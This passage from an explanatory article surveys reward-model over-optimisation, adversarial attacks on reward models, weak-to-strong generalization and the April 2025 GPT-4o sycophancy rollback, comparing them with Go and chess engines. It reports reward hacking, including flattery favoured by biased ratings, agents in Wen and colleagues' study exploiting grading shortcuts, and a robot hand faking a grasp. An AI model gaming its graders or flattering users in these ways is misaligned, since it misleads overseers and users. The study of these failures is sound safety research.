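As a control, Haosen Wang also rewarded the models for answers that were actually correct. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the training method could work with a reliable reward. The smaller model showed no clear gain, so its flat accuracy under the best judge is only weak evidence against that judge. The weakest judges, however, clearly caused the collapse in accuracy.

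Judges that were better at telling right from wrong solutions at the start ended up accepting fewer wrong ones. A judge's advantage over the model it was judging seemed to matter less. The 3-billion-parameter judge was about six times the size of its 0.5-billion-parameter model and reached the experiment's halfway mark for failure after about 26 steps. The 7-billion-parameter judge was only about five times the size of its 1.5-billion-parameter model, but took about 90 steps to reach the same mark. Twelve pairings are too few to settle the question, and only one had a judge smaller than the model in training.

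*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that better reasoning in an evaluator does not reliably make it more resistant to over-optimisation. It also finds the same basic pattern of rising scores and falling quality across training methods and model sizes.

### Scoring each step of a solution

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so a program can search over partial solutions and drop the weak ones early. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin and Pleiss, 2025) tested this on 23 mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter model and its matching process reward model. Tree search used more compute than best-of-n sampling but gave no statistically significant improvement, though a test on 23 problems could easily have missed a modest benefit. The reward model's scores became less reliable as solutions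 got longer, and it did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) explains why search guided by a process reward model (PRM) can fail. Considering more candidate partial solutions makes it likelier that at least one can still lead to the right answer, but also that a bad one, which can't, gets the top score by luck, as in the optimiser's curse. If the program keeps only one candidate at each step, it can't recover from choosing a bad one. A 2% risk of that at each step gives a 45% chance of it happening within 30 steps. Keeping several candidates reduces the risk, because the program then loses every correct path only if that many bad candidates outscore all the good ones.

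*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) treats Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments in the same framework, as a search only one level deep. A deeper search repeats the selection at every level, so errors in the scorer have more chances to cause a bad choice.

Joo and Klabjan's remedy is to keep partial solutions that score well but differ from each other. Similar solutions probably share the scorer's errors, so keeping two of them is a poor hedge. Their rule maximises

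total score − B · √(sum of similarities)

The sum covers all ordered pairs of kept solutions, including each one paired with itself, and similarity runs from 0 to 1. Suppose two near-identical solutions score 0.90 and 0.88, a very different one scores 0.70, and B is 0.5. Keeping the two similar solutions gives 1.78 − 0.5 × √4 = 0.78. Keeping the first and the different one gives 1.60 − 0.5 × √2 = 0.89, so the rule selects that pair. The rule improved search guided by step scores by 17% to 35% on average and beat the alternatives in 14 of 16 settings, without retraining. It protects against errors confined to one group of similar solutions, but not against an error that affects all the solutions.

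### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble combines several reward models, for instance by averaging their scores or subtracting a penalty when they disagree. The penalty assumes that disagreement signals a bad answer. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, using two reward models and a gold model. Among ordinary answers, disagreement had almost no relation to quality (correlation −0.05). Among answers from a model trained to provoke disagreement, the correlation was −0.70. The penalty can therefore help once answers are far from normal, but before that it mostly adds noise. Disagreement also can't reveal a mistake that all the reward models share.

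Bukharin and colleagues used the disagreement to find errors by training an attacking language model to write answers that one reward model, the target, rated above average and another rated very low. In tests on three leading reward models, human annotators confirmed that 79% to 100% of the attacks had made the target prefer the worse of two answers. Ordinary over-optimisation produced such failures in 18% to 24% of cases. A large language model acting as judge recognised 24% of the attacks on one target, while people recognised 83%.

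### Training reward models on attacks

The team added about 1,000 of the attacking answers to the training data, each as the worse answer in a pair, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Language models could then train against the new reward model for two to three times as many steps before their answers began to deteriorate. The process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

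In the test with a gold model, the extra steps raised the best score only slightly. Their main benefit was that the score no longer fell much after its peak. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the final language model worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to each other. The reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark barely changed, rising from 83.3% to 84.0%, so ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how well a reward model withstands optimisation.

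The attack stopped working after two rounds, but the same method produced both the attacks and the test, so this is also weaker evidence than it sounds. As with KataGo, a different attacker might still succeed.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports similar benefits with language models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Language models trained against reward models hardened by adversarial training tended to stay closer to the starting model, and their answers did better in comparisons than those from models trained with the ordinary reward model. Increasing the strength of the adversarial training from medium to high made no statistically significant difference to those comparisons.

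### Retraining on fresh answers

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the language model's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them, so that its training distribution covers those answers. Under the reinforcement learning formula, splitting a distance d into k equal rounds raises the final gold score by β · d · log k. Each added round helps less than the one before: the second adds 0.69 · β · d, the third 0.41 · β · d and the fourth 0.29 · β · d. This calculation assumes that α and β stay constant and that the distances add up. In it, retraining does not reduce the losses from selection on noise.

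Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter language model. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled answers to 1,000 prompts in each round. After the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every variant they tried.

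Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, probably because each model had more data, which still covered the earlier answers. Averaging the scores of reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest model alone. Using their lowest score did much better when the reward models were larger, and came close to the result of training on all rounds.

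The other choice was which version of the language model to start each round from. Wolf and colleagues got the best results by going back to the original model every time. When they continued from the previous round's model, it could not recover from earlier over-optimisation, and its average gold score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth round. A better reward model does not necessarily undo the effects of training against a worse one, partly because the language model's answers have become less varied by then. Going back to the original model avoids this problem but discards whatever the language model learned in earlier rounds.

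### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also encouraged anger, doubts and impulsive decisions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People sometimes rate an answer highly because it agrees with them. In an early assessment, the company said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It published no measurements that separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

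The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured flattery. It also did well in a small trial with users. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial probably shared the new reward's bias. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

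The release began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Retraining a reward model on more ratings of the same kind would not have fixed this, because the ratings favoured agreeable answers. A gold-model experiment would not have revealed it either if the gold model had learned from such ratings. OpenAI has since said that it will test for flattery before each release and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when its metrics are good.

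## Which lessons from games apply to reward models that steer stronger systems?

Engine builders depend heavily on lost games to find and correct errors. When KataGo misjudges a ring of stones, for example, it loses the game, and the result is indisputable. A language model that flatters, however, gets a higher score if its reward model overrates flattery. The engine builders' methods therefore carry over best to tasks that also have indisputable results.

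### The two settings compared

| | Chess and Go | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final check | The rules decide every finished game | Another judgement, if anyone makes one |
| New labels | Programs play millions of games to the end | A person or another model compares each pair |
| Pressure on the evaluator | Search, opposed by the other player's replies | Training that reinforces whatever scores well |
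| Role of the evaluator | Predicts the result | Stands in for the result |

In the AlphaGo paper, the value network approximates the expected outcome when a given policy plays both sides, which in turn approximates the outcome under perfect play (v_θ ≈ v^p ≈ v*). Similarly, a reward model's score approximates what its judges would prefer, and developers hope that those preferences approximate true quality. In a game, search can narrow the gap between v^p and v* because some of its lines reach finished or clearly decided positions, but scoring a thousand sampled answers with a reward model gives no information about whether the judges' preferences were right.

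Reliable labels are also harder to get for reward models than for games. Each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million training games came with a correct result. To label a new pair of answers, a developer needs either a person, who is slow, or an AI judge, which is fast but makes its own mistakes.

Training a language model against a fixed reward model is more like the attack on KataGo than like an ordinary game. In both cases, one system makes huge numbers of attempts against a fixed network, and training reinforces whatever works. The language model's task is easier in one respect, because it writes the whole answer itself, while the adversary had to lure KataGo into a ring move by move. But developers usually penalise the language model for moving far from its starting point, and the adversary had no similar constraint.

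### What happens to an evaluator's error

Suppose a Go program values a certain kind of position at +0.6 when its true value is −1, a loss. The program steers into such positions and loses. If each round of retraining moves the value a quarter of the way towards the results, it falls to +0.2 and then to −0.1, and the program begins to avoid these positions. Retraining can correct the error because the program acts on it and so produces the results needed to correct it. This correction fails for positions that the program wrongly avoids, and it was too weak for large rings of stones, which seldom came up in self-play.

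A reward model gets no such evidence. Suppose 1% of a language model's answers are flattering and the rest are plain. The reward model gives plain answers 0.7, which is what they are worth, and flattering ones 0.9, though they are worth only 0.4. Under the usual KL penalty, with strength λ, the ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1, much as Ataraxos does with its moves in Stratego:

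| | Flattering answers | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| λ = 0.05 | 36% | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| λ = 0.02 | 99.6% | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The reward model overrates flattering answers in every row, and training could continue indefinitely without exposing the error. Somebody outside the training process has to notice that these answers are bad. New comparisons will reveal the error if the reward model has failed to predict its judges' preferences, but will reinforce it if the judges like flattery too.

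An evaluator can be trained on labels that leave out actual outcomes if outcomes are used elsewhere in its development. Engine developers have trained NNUE networks on search scores alone, but they then test the networks in thousands of games. Language models are often tested in trials with users instead. If the judges who labeled the reward model's training data favored flattery, users may favor it too, and the trials may not reveal the problem.

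### Why a weak judge might be enough

Stockfish's first network learned from shallow searches but could guide much deeper ones, because the deeper searches reached positions where the advantage was plain. A reward model might likewise steer a system more capable than its judges, if good and bad answers eventually differ in ways that the judges can recognise.

Judging an answer is also often easier than producing one. Someone who could never find a proof may still be able to check it line by line. But this advantage shrinks when training favors answers that the judge scores highly. In Haosen Wang's experiments, for example, the weakest judges ended up accepting nearly every solution.

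Language models offer another reason for hope. AlphaZero began with random weights and had to learn everything from its games, whereas a large language model has already learned a great deal from text before it sees any judgements. If it can write complicated code, it may also represent whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the judges' labels only have to draw out that knowledge, which they can do even if many of the labels are wrong.

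### Testing the idea with small and large models

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by replacing the human judge with a small language model. They trained the small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

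PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70%, and the same student trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher gets 0.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pre-training compute as the smallest. They had to complete 22 standard language tasks, give the best first move in chess puzzles from Lichess, and predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred.

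| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20%, often above 50% for the largest students | A bonus for confident predictions: from about 25% to nearly 80% across the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% for some small gaps | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the answers and ideal stopping: 30–40% |

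Students nearly always beat their teachers, which is encouraging. But for a given teacher in chess, larger students recovered a smaller share of the performance gap. This matters because the gap in ability between people and AI systems may keep growing. Burns and colleagues got better results by having the weak model teach a slightly larger one, which then taught a larger one still. This method didn't improve results in reward modelling.

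The chess puzzles are also a less direct test than they may seem, because the students learned to choose moves rather than evaluate positions, and they did no search. Reward modelling is the closest match to the problem of steering stronger systems, and it had the poorest results. Even the 30–40% figure overstates what a developer could achieve. Developers could use the extra training on the text of the answers without their preference labels, but Burns and colleagues chose the stopping point by checking against correct labels. Developers supervising a system beyond human ability would not have those labels.

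Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, although training rewarded them for copying, which suggests that the students drew on their own knowledge. But a small model's mistakes may be unusually hard to copy. Future models will have learned from enormous amounts of human writing how people think and err, so they may easily predict a human judge's mistakes. The pre-training data probably also contained human solutions to many of the language tasks, and no such solutions will exist for tasks beyond human ability. Burns and colleagues raise both concerns and say that their results may be too optimistic.

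### What later work found

Later theoretical work also supports the view that the student's prior knowledge matters. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that a student needs pre-training to surpass a weak teacher, based on a mathematical model that greatly simplifies what real networks learn. Its experiments covered hundreds of checkpoints, mainly on judging helpfulness and harmlessness. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits that depend on the teacher's accuracy and on how well its stated probabilities match how often it is right. It also warns against training too long on the teacher's labels.

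A reward model trained on a weaker model's labels can beat that model on familiar data but gain little elsewhere. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained student reward models with 8 billion parameters on labels from teachers with 1 to 1.7 billion. They then tested the students on other datasets that measured the same broad quality, such as harmlessness. In one case, plain training made the student 1.48 percentage points more accurate than its teacher on new comparisons from the same dataset, but only 0.52 points more accurate on another dataset. A student trained with a different method was almost 10 points more accurate than its teacher on one unfamiliar dataset, but nearly 16 points less accurate on the original.

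Le and colleagues also show that PGR can be misleading when the teacher and the comparison model have nearly the same score. One of their students had a PGR of 1,537.5%. If a teacher scores 70.0%, the student 71.5%, and the comparison model 70.1%, the PGR would be 1,500%, even though the student beat the teacher by only 1.5 points.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues report a much higher PGR for chat preferences in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, about 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. The student had 4 billion parameters and the teacher had 0.5 billion. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, while another of their methods worked on mathematics but not on code.

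The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each time they received a PGR calculated from the correct labels. The students trained without those labels, but the agents used them indirectly to choose among methods. The result therefore shows how well a search for training methods can work when correct labels are available to measure success.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates when the teacher's label is likely to be wrong and combines it with the strong model's own opinion. It had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the small experiment, but in production it gained half a point, which was within the noise. The strong model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels, perhaps because the researchers asked it only for a one-word choice between two answers.

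All these experiments measure accuracy on fixed sets of examples. None trains a language model against the resulting reward model, so they don't show whether the reward model would stay accurate under optimisation.

### The case for expecting exploitation

FAR.AI, which worked on the KataGo attacks, makes the case for concern in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many proposals for making AI safe use a helper system, such as a reward model, to train or check a main system. FAR.AI knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial problem that had withstood a well-resourced attack. If the helper has exploitable errors, training the main system to get a high score from it will tend to find them. The main system doesn't have to be clever or intend to deceive, since very simple algorithms can find inputs that fool much more complicated networks.

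FAR.AI chose Go partly because it expected Go programs to be hard to exploit. In Go, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a program's whole purpose is to resist opponents. KataGo also uses search to correct its network. Reward models usually have neither advantage. Gleave and colleagues draw the general lesson that a system can be very capable in typical situations and still do badly in the worst case.

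Weaknesses in Go engines don't establish that every learned evaluator is vulnerable, and FAR.AI acknowledges that results in Go may not generalise to other settings. The attacks by Bukharin and colleagues are more direct evidence that reward models have exploitable errors, because they made leading reward models score worse answers higher. Whether such errors ruin the language model being trained also depends on how far training goes and how quickly people correct the reward model.

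The main reply to this argument is that people can correct the reward model during training. If a language model begins to exploit an error in the reward model, its strange answers appear in the next batch that people judge, and their judgements can correct the error. FAR.AI accepts that this helps but warns that the language model may find new errors faster than people can label them, or may learn to fool the people as well. For example, a simulated robot hand once learned to look as if it was grasping an object when it wasn't.

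The first danger is less serious if the reward model generalises from each correction. If labelling a few flattering answers teaches it about flattery in general, people can probably keep up. What KataGo learned about one kind of ring did not carry over to the next, which is discouraging. A large language model may generalise better, since it already has a concept of flattery, while KataGo apparently had no general concept of a ring.

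FAR.AI rates the risk of exploitation as high for reinforcement learning against a reward model. It rates the risk as low to medium for tools that only inspect a finished model, because the model gets no training signal for fooling them. That protection weakens if developers keep adjusting the training until the model passes their inspection. In March 2023, FAR.AI subjectively estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never would.

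### Does alignment need a robust grader?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that a safe system does not need a grader that withstands every input. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

Turner's argument depends on the difference between wanting a good result and wanting a high grade. Suppose one coding assistant picks whatever plan it expects a grader to rate highest. If it can think of a plan that would fool the grader, it has a reason to choose that plan, and a more capable assistant can think of more such plans. Suppose a second assistant wants the software to work. It may misjudge a plan by accident, but it has no reason to look for plans that fool its own judgement, because those plans don't produce working software. Its motives can therefore be somewhat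 imperfect without leading to disaster.

Turner and FAR.AI can both be right, because Turner is describing how a trained system makes decisions, while FAR.AI's argument is mostly about training, which can reinforce an exploit whatever the system's motives. Turner's approach requires that training with an imperfect reward produce a system motivated by the task itself, and that this motive last as the system becomes more capable. He thinks it is easy to describe plausible ways for this to happen, but those descriptions are not experimental evidence.

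Game engines provide little evidence for or against Turner's claim that a well-motivated system won't seek out its own errors. An engine with search is close to Turner's first assistant, since it picks moves for their scores. KataGo without search plays moves directly from its network's output, and it still lost every test game to the cyclic adversary, so the blind spot remained without explicit optimisation of a score. But an outside opponent was exploiting the blind spot in those games, and Turner's claim is about errors that a system seeks out itself.

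### Christiano's reading of AlphaGo Zero

Another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, drew a more hopeful lesson from Go in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). AlphaGo Zero repeatedly uses search to improve on its network's judgement, then trains the network to reproduce the improved judgement. The same loop might work for answering questions. A model could break a hard question into parts, use copies of itself to answer them, and combine the answers. Learning to give the combined answer directly would then let it take on harder questions in the next round.

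For example, a model that can't judge a long contract at once might check each clause separately, list the conflicts and then judge the whole. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls this iterated amplification. The method is attractive because the training signal comes from answers to easier questions, so nobody has to write down a reward for the hardest ones.

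The proposal assumes that the first model is close enough to having the right aims, and that thinking longer and training on the result both preserve those aims. Christiano says that using AlphaGo Zero's search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment.

Charlie Steiner points out in a comment on the post that someone eventually wins a game of Go, even if both players move at random. This keeps the network's predictions tied to reality, whereas a chain of questions and answers has no winner to check predictions against. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded than amplification in general.

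Errors can also add up when a question is broken into parts. If a model answers each of 64 smaller questions correctly 99% of the time, it gets all 64 right only 53% of the time. Checking answers against each other helps with random mistakes but not with a blind spot that every copy of the model shares. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* compares this to KataGo, whose network learned from its own searches for years and still misjudged rings of stones.

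AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, objects to the analogy because people judge a Go program only by its strength and don't usually distinguish between how capable it is and whether it has the right aim. AlphaGo Zero's success therefore can't show that a system keeps its aims as it grows more capable. In MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects more broadly that he sees no single, concrete version of the proposal in which all the parts work together.

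### Tasks with a final check

Some language model work is much closer to a game. In a machine-checked proof, every step is written in a formal language and a small program verifies that it follows from the rules, so persuasive writing doesn't help a false proof pass. A learned evaluator can guide the search for a proof as a value network guides the search for moves. If it overrates a dead end, the search wastes time, but the checker still rejects any invalid proof. Developers can therefore optimise much harder against such an evaluator than against one whose judgement is final.

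The check covers only the formal statement, so somebody still has to confirm that the statement means what people intended. Tests of code guarantee less because they try only some of the possible inputs. A program that fails on 1% of inputs will pass 50 random tests about 60% of the time. Training that rewards passing the tests can also favour programs that handle the tested cases and little else.

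Wen and colleagues encountered this problem in tasks they had designed to be easy to grade. In the mathematics task, their agents had to judge whether solutions were correct, with help from a weak model's labels. One agent found that the most common answer to a problem was often right, so it could do well without learning anything from the labels. In the coding task, the agents worked out which solutions probably came from the same language model and which models were usually right. Limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

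For tasks that need open-ended judgement, such as giving advice or making a long-term plan, the result may not be clear for years, if ever. Developers can check parts of an answer, including its arithmetic and whether its sources exist, but an answer that passes these checks can still be bad advice.

A final check also protects good answers that judges would reject. In the second game of their 2016 match, AlphaGo surprised Lee Sedol with move 37, a shoulder hit on the fifth line. Players learn to make shoulder hits on the third or fourth line, and some observers thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win, and professionals now accept the idea. A reward model trained on expert opinion in 2016 would probably have given it a low score. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) include move 37 among 26 cases in which AI systems surprised researchers, sometimes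 with discoveries and sometimes by exploiting badly specified rewards. They argue that the same creativity produces both, and that telling them apart requires rigorous verification and human judgement.

### Which engine practices carry over

The lesson of retraining on current outputs applies fairly well to reward models. AlphaZero keeps training on new games as its play improves, and in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, adding new comparisons in each round greatly reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. But those comparisons came from a gold model that was right by definition. When humans make the comparisons, retraining can correct only the errors they notice.

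Keeping inputs within the evaluator's range is harder for reward models than for chess engines. A chess engine can play out captures until it reaches a quiet position, but nobody has an equivalent procedure for turning an unfamiliar essay into a familiar one. Breaking a question into smaller ones may sometimes work. Developers can also try to widen the range, as Le and colleagues did by penalising the reward model when its internal signals moved too far from those of the original pre-trained model. The penalty gave the best or equal-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons on familiar and unfamiliar data, but one student model trained this way was still 2.61 points less accurate than its weak teacher on an unfamiliar dataset.

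Limiting optimisation works in both settings, but developers need to know when to stop. Ataraxos played far better with a penalty for straying from its network's usual moves, and its developers could choose the penalty's strength by testing it in games. Developers of language models need trusted judgements instead. In Burns and colleagues' reward-modelling test, students with much weaker teachers often improved at first, then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 percentage points, but developers would need the correct labels to find that moment. A KL penalty limits how far the language model moves, but developers still need another way to tell when its answers start to get worse.

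Training adversaries is a good way to find faults in both kinds of evaluator, but a less reliable way to remove them. Bukharin and colleagues' hardened reward models withstood longer training, but the attacks used to test them came from the same method as the attacks they learned from. In Go, new adversaries beat every defence that Tseng and colleagues tried. Similarly, training an image classifier on slightly altered images can make it resist the attack used in training while leaving it open to altered images made to fool a different network. A hardened reward model therefore also needs testing against attackers that had no part in its training.
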